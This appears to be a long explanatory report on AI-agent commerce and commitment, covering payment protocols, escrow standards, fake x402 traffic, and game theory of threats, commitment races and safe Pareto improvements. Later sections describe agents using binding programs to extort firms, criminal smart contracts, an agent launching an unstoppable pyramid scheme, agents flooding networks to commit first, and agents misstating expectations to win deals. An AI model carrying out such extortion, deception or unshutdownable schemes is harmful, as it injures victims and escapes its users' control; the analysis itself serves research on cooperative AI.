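### Proving what the user authorised

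A shop that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the agent's user wanted the goods. Google's AP2 addresses this with mandates, which Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes as signed digital contracts that prove a user's instructions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the seller that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them.

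If the user is present, they approve the final order themselves. Otherwise, it works like this:

1. The user signs limits on what the agent may buy and pay, together with the agent's public key. The screen where they sign must run on ordinary code, not a language model.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs a description of the order.
3. The agent signs both mandates for that order with its own key.
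4. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the order is within the user's limits.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, but it also relies on the agent to follow some rules. For example, an agent must not reuse a permission for a second order unless the first order failed. An agent that ignored this rule might place several orders, each within the limit, unless a payment company kept track of them.

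In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each side saw and approved. AP2 leaves others to resolve the dispute, and it doesn't yet cover agents that pass their authority to other agents. A mandate can prove that the forecasting firm agreed to pay 3 for the weather data, but it can't stop the seller from taking the payment and sending nothing.

### Paying

x402 takes its name from 402, "Payment Required", a status code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe how a payment works:

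1. An agent requests something from a website, such as a weather reading, and the site replies with its price.
2. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.
3. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

The facilitator passes the money straight to the seller and never returns it, so one side still has to go first. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, examined bug reports from software projects in this field and found nine about payments. In one case, the software delivered finished work even though the payment had failed. In another, a server rejected a valid payment. Developers responded to such faults by withholding the service until the payment went through, so the buyer goes first. But the average payment was only 5.5 cents,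 so a buyer risks little each time. Schelling's proposal to split a large exchange into many small ones relies on the same protection.

In a summary of research it funded, Visa distinguishes these tiny payments from larger purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, and expects cards to suit the larger ones. Services such as Visa Intelligent Commerce extend existing fraud and authorisation checks to orders that agents place. Card networks also let buyers dispute a payment, but Visa acknowledges that the rules assume a human buyer and one clear order. There is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

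### Identity and reputation

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on a blockchain. One records who an agent is, another records what its clients say about it, and the third records whether independent checkers have examined its work (Singh, 2026).

ERC-8004 is formally a draft, but people already use it. On 3 August 2026, Jin, Wu and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback across 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, so at least 95% of the agents registered there had no feedback. Most of the feedback (79%) was on Base, which had 10.5% of the identities and an average of about ten pieces of feedback per registered agent.

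These counts don't show how many of the reviewers were real, independent customers. An operator with several wallets could praise its own agent.

### One job under ERC-8183

Suppose the forecasting firm will pay 3 to have a week of weather readings checked for errors. Its agent is the client, the agent that does the work is the provider, and an evaluator decides whether the work is acceptable. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out the steps:

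1. The client creates the job, with a description, a deadline and an evaluator. It can name the provider now or later. The two sides then agree on the price of 3.
2. The client funds the job, and the contract takes 3 from its account. The client can no longer withdraw the money by itself.
3. The provider does the work, sends it separately and posts a reference to it, such as a hash.
4. If the evaluator marks the job complete, the contract pays the provider 3, minus any platform fee. If the evaluator rejects the work, the client gets its 3 back.
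5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

Crapis and colleagues warn in the draft that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily". The provider can't appeal a rejection, because rejections are final and the standard includes no way to resolve disputes. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring a deposit from the evaluator.

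The client chooses the evaluator and may choose itself, so it can reject good work. A participant in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* described a scheme that would prevent this by assigning evaluators at random from those who have put up deposits. The scheme could work within the draft, which allows the evaluator to be a smart contract.

The deadline also favours the client. If an honest evaluator goes offline after the provider has submitted good work, the client gets the refund and may already have the work. The provider should ask for a long deadline and an evaluator that is unlikely to go offline.

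The draft requires the client to state the price it expects when it pays, so that nobody can change the price at the last moment. The sample code published with the draft omits this check and lets the provider set the price. A provider could raise it just before the client's payment went through, and the contract would lock up as much as the client had allowed it to take.

The sample contract also has an administrator who can replace its code while it holds other people's money, and can raise the fees to the whole price after the provider has finished the work. A project could remove these powers, but an agent that reads the code before signing should check who holds them.

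At least some deployments of ERC-8183 have moved beyond test networks. The documentation for *erc8183 0.5.0*, a software library, lists a contract on the main network of the blockchain Monad. AgentLux has published a similar escrow contract that it says it uses for service jobs. But one evaluator project said in the *ERC-8183* discussion that it was still on a test network, did not yet require deposits and was preparing for an outside audit.

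A contract's presence on a main network doesn't show how much money has passed through it. The large studies by Ling, Jin and their colleagues don't show this either, because they counted payments and identities, not escrowed jobs.

### How much of the traffic is real

Press reports in April 2026 credited x402 with about 69,000 active agents, 165 million transactions and $50 million in payments. TFTC reports that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that launched x402, released these figures around the time it opened its own marketplace for paid services. Other counts cover different periods and treat suspicious traffic differently.

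| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, reported by TFTC | All x402 payments to April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without identified fake and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin, Wu and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026, unfiltered | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |

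Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out at about 14 cents.

Faking x402 traffic is cheap because facilitators pay the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Someone who wants a service to look popular can pay themselves millions of times and keep nearly all the money.

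The usual signs of fake trading don't work here, because honest agents also make rapid, identical payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues instead traced whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They sorted the payments into three groups:

- In 21.2% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed within a completely closed group. These payments made up 54% of the total value.
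- Another 63.8% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because they had the same source of funds.
- The remaining 15.0% went to someone with no known link to the payer.

In one linked group, a funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

A company might manage wallets for many genuine customers and fund them all from one account, so linked wallets don't prove fraud. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for real, independent trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million over the 280 days. The lower figure counts only money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue from a payer with no known link to it. Even some of that trade may not be genuine, because the method may have missed some links.

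The catalogue also makes the market look larger than it is. It listed 25,163 paid services on Base, but these had only 811 payment recipients between them, and 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the services, just over half responded with a request for payment.

The data company Artemis has published its own estimates of fake traffic. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis's December 2025 analysis flagged about 48% of transactions and 81% of transaction value. Four Pillars reports that Artemis flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis keeps its full method secret so that cheats can't evade it, but this also prevents others from checking the results.

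The most recent figures are lower. Jin, Wu and colleagues counted $639,049 in 30 days, compared with an average of about $4.7 million per 30 days in the study by Ling and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different lists of facilitators. But CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* also reports a 77% fall from a peak in November 2025, after adjusting for suspicious traffic.

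These sources don't show how many agents are making payments. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying wallets on Base, but three operators accounted for more than half of the payments. Payment records also don't show whether a language model chose a purchase or an ordinary script triggered it.

### Agents that hold their own keys

Payment records don't show where a payer keeps its secret key either, so we can't tell from the usage figures how many agents keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, out of their owners' reach. ERC-8183 doesn't require anyone to store keys this way.

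BuilderNet and Secret are working services that rely on enclaves, though neither is an AI agent. The evidence on language-model agents comes mostly from trials, such as one of the OpenClaw chatbot with an attested guardrail, and these don't show that people trust such agents with much money.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether agents could trade real goods for people. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling in ordinary language, without asking the employees to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

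The agents didn't have to enforce these deals, because Anthropic had promised the participants that the trades would go ahead. The participants met afterwards to swap the goods in person. Each had a budget of $100. At the end, the company added what they had earned, subtracted what they had spent, and paid out the balance as a gift card. Because the company controlled the money, buyers couldn't refuse to pay. A seller could have kept an item, but would have had to face the colleague who bought it. The published account describes no escrow and doesn't give the share of deals that ended in a swap.

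The experiment shows that agents can reach agreements people are willing to honour when those people are coworkers and their employer handles the payments. It didn't test how agents or their owners would behave among strangers.

Some of the deals were also mistakes or unequal bargains. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. In parallel markets where no goods changed hands, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model represented them. A buyer who doesn't notice a bad deal is unlikely to object before an escrow contract's deadline.

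## Do the same tools make threats more effective?

An unstoppable program can pay for every weather file it accepts. It could just as reliably publish stolen files unless the victim pays.

### Why most threats are empty

Suppose an agent has stolen a forecasting firm's unreleased forecasts and threatens to publish them unless the firm pays 4. Publication would cost the firm 6 in lost sales. It would also cost the agent 1, because it would help investigators trace the theft.

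| What happens | Threatener | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays | 4 | −4 |
| The firm refuses, and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The firm refuses, and the threatener publishes | −1 | −6 |

Once the firm has refused, the threatener can only lose by publishing, so it does nothing. The firm expects this and refuses. Now suppose the threatener first gives the forecasts to a program that will publish them on Friday unless the firm has paid 4. The firm loses 4 if it pays and 6 if it doesn't, so it pays. The program never publishes the forecasts, and the threatener never loses the 1 that publishing would have cost it.

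This works only if the firm believes the program will run. If the firm thinks the program will publish with probability *b*, refusing costs the firm 6*b* on average, so it pays 4 only if *b* is above two thirds. The flaws in contracts and trusted hardware therefore weaken threats as well as promises. However, the threatener can compensate by asking for less, since a demand of 2 works if *b* is above one third.

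A threat also has to include a believable promise not to repeat it, because the firm has little reason to pay if the threatener can return next week with the same forecasts. Code can't prove that no other copy of the forecasts exists. Escrow may help more when the attacker has something to hand over or release. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) examines the extortion of validators, the computers that check and propose Ethereum's blocks. In its model, a smart contract acts as a neutral escrow between attacker and victim. The paper calls the attack "viable and likely", although criminals would first have to solve difficult technical problems.

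Some threats are credible without any device. If the thief could sell the forecasts to a rival for more than 1, it would gain by carrying out the threat, and the firm would know it.

### Binding oneself to refuse

The firm could move first by visibly removing its own ability to pay. A threatener that then bound itself to publish would lose 1 and gain nothing, so it has no reason to make the threat. But if the threatener has already bound itself, or does so without noticing the firm's commitment, the program publishes, and the threatener loses 1 and the firm loses 6.

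*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to delete some of its own future moves. Players deploy their contracts in a fixed order, and an earlier contract can react to later ones. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing.

If the threatener commits first, it can deploy a program that publishes even if the firm later binds itself to refuse. Committing to refuse then gains the firm nothing, so it pays. If the firm commits first, it can bind itself to refuse whatever the threatener deploys later, and the threatener does best by leaving it alone.

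*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the letters that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy has already bound itself to strike if the letter contains such an order. Writing the order would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

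A third party can sometimes undo a threat too. In a three-player example by Landis and Schwartzbach, one player's threat works only because a third player is expected to react in a certain way. The third player can defeat the threat by binding itself first to react differently. If it binds itself last, the others know it will then do what suits it best, so the threat still works.

Refusal is also less effective if threateners can't tell who has committed to it. Suppose a threatener sends binding threats to many firms, and a share *r* of them refuse. The threatener earns an average of 4(1 − *r*) − *r*, or 4 − 5*r*, per firm, which is positive as long as fewer than 80% refuse. Below that share, each firm that refuses loses 6 instead of 4, though its refusal helps all the firms by making threats less profitable.

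A target might avoid a threat by declining to examine the commitment behind it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that this makes complex threats harder to establish than cooperative promises, because a target has little reason to help verify a threat. Simple automatic devices, such as a short contract on a public blockchain, are the exception because anyone can read them, so the threatener doesn't need the target's help. Both sides also have a reason to hurry, because acting early is an advantage.

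### What the first contract can take

The first player to deploy a contract can sometimes take most of the gains in an ordinary market. Suppose three buyers, who value an item at 2, 3 and 5 respectively, bid for two identical items. Each knows the others' values, and the two highest bidders pay what they bid. The buyer who values an item at 2 won't bid more than that, so the other two win by bidding slightly more.

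The buyer at 5 can instead deploy a contract first. The contract commits it to bid two cents if the others bind themselves to bid one cent, and slightly over 2, as before, if they don't. If they agree, the buyer at 5 wins one item for two cents, and the others each have an even chance of getting the second for one cent. Both of them prefer this to the ordinary auction.

The buyer at 2 could deploy a similar contract, but it would have to threaten to bid slightly over 3 if anyone refused. The table leaves out amounts of a few cents.

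| | Ordinary auction | Contract by the buyer at 5 | Contract by the buyer at 2 | Contract by the buyer at 2, if the others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the buyer at 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gain of the buyer at 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gain of the buyer at 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Seller's revenue | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes the attack of which this is a small case. In larger auctions, the leader can offer free items to buyers with unusually high values, because they would otherwise rather pay than enter a lottery. If buyers' values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions when buyers outnumber items by less than 53%. It applies in theory to the auction for space in Ethereum's blocks, though real buyers can only estimate each other's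 values.

A block producer could also use a contract to charge a monopoly price. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, consider a customer who gains 1 if a transaction goes through at once and slightly less with each block of delay. Suppose each delay reduces the gain by a tenth. The next producer can normally charge only 0.1, because the customer could wait for a cheaper one. But it could deploy this contract first:

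1. If any later producer commits to a price below 1, include the transaction for free.
2. Otherwise, charge the customer the full 1.

A later producer that cuts its price loses the customer to the free offer, so it earns nothing whether or not it cuts. If all the later producers keep their price at 1, the first producer takes the customer's entire gain. The first producer could also pay the others a little to comply.

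The customer may be able to counter this in a way the model leaves out, by paying a rival 0.1 to commit to a lower price. That would trigger the free offer and leave the customer with 0.9, but the customer would have to arrange it before the rival deployed its own contract. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach thought that the attack wasn't yet feasible, partly because the instruction sets of most blockchains are too limited.

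Agents may also learn to claim this advantage. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed agents to compete for the first move, for example by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that refuses threats still has to accept fair offers, which can look much like threats. "Pay 4 or I will publish your forecasts" and "pay 3 or I will keep my weather data" both attach a consequence to not paying. If the agent refuses both, it loses the gain of 2 from the weather sale.

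One possible test of whether a proposal is a threat is whether carrying out the consequence would hurt the party that proposed it. The thief would lose 1 by publishing, while the weather seller saves 1 by not preparing the file. In the auction, the buyer with a value of 2 would lose 1 by carrying out its threat, while the buyer with a value of 5 would only fall back on its normal bid. Landis and Schwartzbach accordingly describe the highest-value buyer's contract as closer to a proposal for mutual benefit, though not for the seller.

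But by this test, Schelling's house buyer would also be making a threat, though most people would call it hard bargaining. To get a better price, he has deliberately arranged to walk away from a price of $17,000, even though buying at that price would be profitable for him.

The agent could instead ask whether refusing would leave it worse off than if it had never met the other party. The house seller passes this test, because he still has his house if the agent refuses, but the forecasting firm fails it. However, a ransomware gang could lock a victim's files and then offer the key for 4, which is a good deal compared with leaving them locked. The agent must therefore compare the offer with its position before the attack, and it may not know who locked the files.

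Some cases are hard to judge even when everyone knows the facts. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, Hajjar (2024) considers people who deposit tokens in an automated exchange and earn fees from its trades. The exchange's owners want a share of those fees. A depositor who moves alone to a copy of the exchange that takes no such share may lose money, because traders prefer the larger pool. Hajjar proposes a contract that moves the depositors' tokens to the copy and locks them there if the owners' share exceeds a set limit.

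The depositors would only be withdrawing their own money, as customers do in a boycott. But they would also accept a loss to deter the owners from taking a larger share, which makes the contract resemble a threat. An agent bound to refuse all threats would need a rule for deciding whether such contracts count, and a threatener could study that rule and reword its demand so that it doesn't count as a threat.

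### Which games are immune

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting players deploy contracts, in any order, doesn't change its equilibrium payoffs. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. An attacker needs an outcome it prefers to the equilibrium, and a worse one that it can impose on anyone who resists.

Two escrow designs with the same purpose show how easily one can miss a weakness. Landis and Schwartzbach found that a simplified version of the contract by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari is vulnerable. Suppose the weather buyer and seller each deposit 1. The seller could bind itself to send a wrong file unless the buyer binds itself to complain about the right one. The buyer then has two choices:

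- If it agrees, it gets data worth 5, pays 3 and loses its deposit for a false complaint, which leaves it with a gain of 1.
- If it doesn't agree, it receives a wrong file and gets its money back, so it gains nothing.

The buyer agrees and gains 1 instead of the 2 it would get from an honest sale. But the seller earns no more than it would by trading honestly. The attack therefore depends on the assumption that the seller will harm the buyer when the seller loses nothing by doing so.

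The other escrow, designed by Schwartzbach, is immune. If the buyer complains and the seller contests the complaint, both put up deposits and an outside judge decides. The judge might wrongly punish the seller, so the seller no longer wants to provoke a false complaint. The buyer would also do better to let the seller carry out the threat than to complain falsely. This holds if the judge is wrong less than half the time and the deposits are the right size.

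Checking a game for immunity can be difficult because there are so many possible contracts. If a player has 20 separate choices between two moves, its contract can allow the first move, the second or both at each choice. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible contracts, without counting the ways other players' contracts might react.

For two players who can see every move, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method that works backwards from the possible endings. Its running time grows only with the number of positions multiplied by the number of endings. In the forecasting example, the method shows that the threatener can force the firm to accept −4 because the threatener can impose −6 on the other branch. If the firm commits first, it can secure 0.

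With more players and hidden moves, the problem is NP-hard even if only one player can deploy a contract, so no known method is fast for every such game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a game is immune when every player can commit, it is also immune when only some can, so a designer who has established the first case can skip the others.

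### Giving the threatener a worthless target

A principal could also reduce the damage from a threat that is carried out by giving its agent a surrogate goal. The agent then cares about something the principal doesn't value, and threateners can target that instead.

For example, the forecasting firm could make its agent treat publishing a meaningless file as a loss of 6. The agent would then pay 4 to prevent that, just as it would to keep the real forecasts from being published. If publishing the meaningless file costs the threatener slightly less, the threatener should prefer to threaten that instead. The firm still pays when the threat succeeds, but it loses nothing if the program publishes the file.

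Suppose one threat in ten ends in publication, perhaps because a payment arrives late. With the real forecasts, the firm loses 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 on average. With the meaningless file, it loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The threatener does about as well either way, so it has no reason to object.

The firm, however, would rather not pay for a worthless file. If it can override its agent, the threatener will expect the firm to refuse and will go back to threatening the real forecasts. So the agent's goal must itself be a binding commitment. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this point about delegation in general, citing work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. It adds that an agent with a different goal may be no more transparent to others than its principal.

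The agent also must not be more willing to pay to protect the meaningless file than to protect the forecasts, or it will attract more threats. A surrogate goal can't deflect someone who simply wants to hurt the firm. Surrogate goals are an early example of safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to make conflict less harmful for everyone involved.

### Contracts written for crime

Commitment devices can also help criminals trust each other's promises, which they can't enforce in court. In 2016, a year after Ethereum launched, Juels, Kosba and Shi studied "criminal smart contracts" in *The Ring of Gyges*. These contracts would pay a stranger for committing a crime. They considered contracts for leaking secret documents, stealing secret keys, and committing physical crimes such as arson and murder.

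Criminals who hire strangers usually rely on go-betweens or reputation systems, which the police can infiltrate. A smart contract could replace both. But Juels and colleagues found that guaranteeing a fair exchange of goods for money isn't enough. If a contract offers a reward for a company's secret key, the company could cancel the key and then hand it over to collect the reward. The contract must guarantee that either the crime achieves its purpose and the criminal gets paid, or neither happens. The researchers concluded that criminals could meet this requirement, and that contracts for leaking documents were already practical.

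It is unclear whether anyone has since used such a contract. Ten years later, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists a similar idea as a future risk. In that version, a language model would judge whether someone had committed the crime, because the evidence is often too varied for ordinary code to check. The model could make the same mistakes as the AI judges of honest work, and a fraudster might persuade it to pay for a crime that never happened.

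Other crimes involving smart contracts are well established. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions fraud and money laundering. Marino and Juels worry that an agent told to increase its holdings could launch a pyramid scheme that nobody can shut down, even if its user never intended a crime.

### Rules against destructive contracts

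A platform that enforces agents' agreements could refuse to enforce threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests a ban on extortion in a shared system for verifying commitments, and argues that participants would benefit on average. Human law already works this way, since a kidnapper can't ask a court to enforce a contract to kill a hostage.

Writing the ban as code is harder. The thief could lock a deposit of 1.5 that it gets back only if it receives 4 or publishes a certain file. If it weren't paid, it would rather publish and lose 1 than keep the file private and lose 1.5. The platform could mistake this for a publisher's guarantee to release a report on time. Banning every contract that can destroy money wouldn't stop the thief, because it could have the forfeited deposit sent to a charity instead. The ban would also rule out the research pledge, which destroys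 forfeited deposits.

A narrower approach is to let agents choose only from approved templates. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies deposit-backed contracts in which each party's investment depends on the others'. These contracts can produce efficient outcomes in symmetric investment games, even without commitments that the paper classes as implausible. Templates like this leave little room for extortion, but they also exclude many useful agreements.

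A threatener can avoid a platform's rules by using a public blockchain or its own hardware, but it still needs to be able to spend the money it receives. Marino and Juels point out that exchanges can identify their customers and that issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze funds. However, criminals can use exchanges with weak checks or services that hide where money came from. Freezing the 4 after the firm has paid doesn't help the firm unless someone returns the money.

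## Does the ability to commit start a race to commit first?

If the first agent to deploy a contract can take most of the gains, every agent has a reason to deploy early, perhaps before it knows enough to choose good terms. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race and warns that two agents could bind themselves to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done.

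### Two agents and six points

Suppose two agents, A and B, run a weather service together. It earns 6, and they have to agree on how to split it. Each can stand firm and insist on the larger share, or yield. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent does best by standing firm if its partner yields, and by yielding if its partner stands firm.

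In one equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If the other agent stands firm with probability *p*, an agent earns an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* by yielding and 4(1 − *p*) by standing firm. These payoffs are equal when *p* is one third. Each agent then earns 2⅔ on average, and both stand firm one time in nine.

Now suppose A can visibly bind itself to stand firm before B chooses. B then gets 2 if it yields and 0 if it stands firm, so it yields and A gets 4. The agent that commits first therefore gets 2 more than the other. But if B also binds itself to stand firm before it sees A's commitment, both get 0.

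To see how much damage this can do, suppose each agent decides whether to bind itself without knowing what the other is doing. Each then sees the other's choice, and an agent that is still free can react. If B binds itself with probability *c*, A earns 4(1 − *c*) on average by binding itself. If A waits, it earns 2 when B has bound itself and 2⅔ when B hasn't. A therefore does better by binding itself when *c* is below 40%.

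If each agent binds itself 40% of the time, neither gains by changing. They now collide 20% of the time instead of 11%, and each earns 2.4 on average instead of 2⅔. Both would be better off if neither could commit, although each would want the ability if the other lacked it.

### Why agents might not wait

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

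"First" refers to what the agents know when they choose, not to the date. For example, a developer might release an agent in January that yields to any agent that has bound itself. If another developer learns this in March and builds an agent that always stands firm, the March agent gets 4.

Both agents would benefit from studying the situation before committing, but each would gain by committing while the other is still studying. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies. One classifies a demand as bullying if it asks for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each classifies the other as a bully, and they go to war.

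People rarely end up in fights like this, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might. They could make drastic commitments by altering their own code, and others might find those commitments easier to believe. Some might also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to protect a reputation. He isn't certain the problem is a big one.

### What commitment technology changes

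When agents can deploy commitments in seconds, they have less time to think before a rival binds itself. Fast verification makes collisions less likely, because it shortens the period in which both can commit without seeing the other's commitment. If commitments in the weather split became visible instantly, the agents would never collide because the slower one would yield, but it would still get 2 instead of 4.

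An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying such a commitment takes time, both may have locked in the demand before either discovers the conflict.

Visibility also makes aggressive commitments more tempting, since a commitment can win concessions only if others can see it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes this effect, but adds that transparency could also let agents verify each other's cooperative commitments.

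Irrevocable commitments win larger concessions but make collisions worse, so an agent might add a clause that cancels its demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents might refuse to add such a clause because a partner that knew about it could exploit it with a high demand. In the weather split, an agent with this clause gets only 2 against any partner that commits unconditionally.

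A blockchain could reduce this problem because it records transactions in order. Each agent's contract could be written to take effect only if no incompatible contract came before it. The later agent would then be free to yield and get 2, and nobody could exploit the clause by committing afterwards. But the agents would still compete to be first, and they could bribe block producers to record their contracts first. The ledger also wouldn't show commitments made elsewhere, such as in an enclave.

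Conditional commitments can remove much of the reason to commit first. If both agents submit a program that yields only to an exact copy of itself, each gets 3, and an agent that switches to any other program gets at most 2. The program still collides with an agent already bound to stand firm, and both sides must accept an equal split.

### Which split is fair?

An equal split is an obvious choice when both agents are in the same position, but most real deals aren't symmetrical. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. One option gives one player 4 and the other player 1, and the second option gives them 2 each. They could also toss a fair coin to choose between the two options.

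| Agreement | Average payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Second option | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The first option gives the largest total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and the coin toss gives the largest product. All three are defensible, and two companies could train their agents to prefer different ones without either intending to cheat.

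Conditional commitments don't settle this disagreement. Suppose one agent promises to accept the first option if the other agent does, and the other makes the same promise about the second option. Neither condition is met, so the agents may get nothing even if they understand each other's programs perfectly.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow several norms and look for one that both sides accept. This significantly increased cooperation in their experiments with trained agents. But an agent that switches norms easily is also easier to exploit, because its partner can insist on the norm that most favors the partner. Refusing to switch reduces this risk but makes the agents fail to reach agreement more often.

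Even in a symmetrical game, players may reject a fair compromise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if both players of Chicken expect to win, neither sees any benefit in tossing a coin. In the weather split, an agent that expects its partner to yield more than three times in four would rather stand firm than accept 3. It might also claim to expect this when it doesn't, to get a better deal.

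### Making the collision harmless

The agents might find it easier to agree on what should happen if their commitments conflict. A safe Pareto improvement leaves the bargaining as it is but makes some outcomes better, so that nobody ends up worse off. Surrogate goals are one example. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gives another, in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert.

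Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both commissions raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. They could do this by cutting the commissions' pay after a clash.

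| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But when those demands clash, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 3. The countries don't need to predict how often clashes will happen or agree on who deserves the desert.

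Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for careful strategists, but a language model might violate the second if it plays more cautiously when an outcome is called "war" than when it is given only as −3.

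Each country's instruction must also depend on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and gain 5.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get nothing.

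Each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that never changes its choice. Both therefore submit stubborn programs that demand their own favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. They could avoid this by placing each stubborn program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs the stubborn program.
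2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two stubborn programs would do against each other.
3. It compares the two sides' proposals for replacing that outcome with one that is at least as good for both.
4. If the proposals match, it carries them out. Otherwise, it makes the stubborn program's choice.

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the stubborn ones clash, each principal gets 1 instead of nothing.

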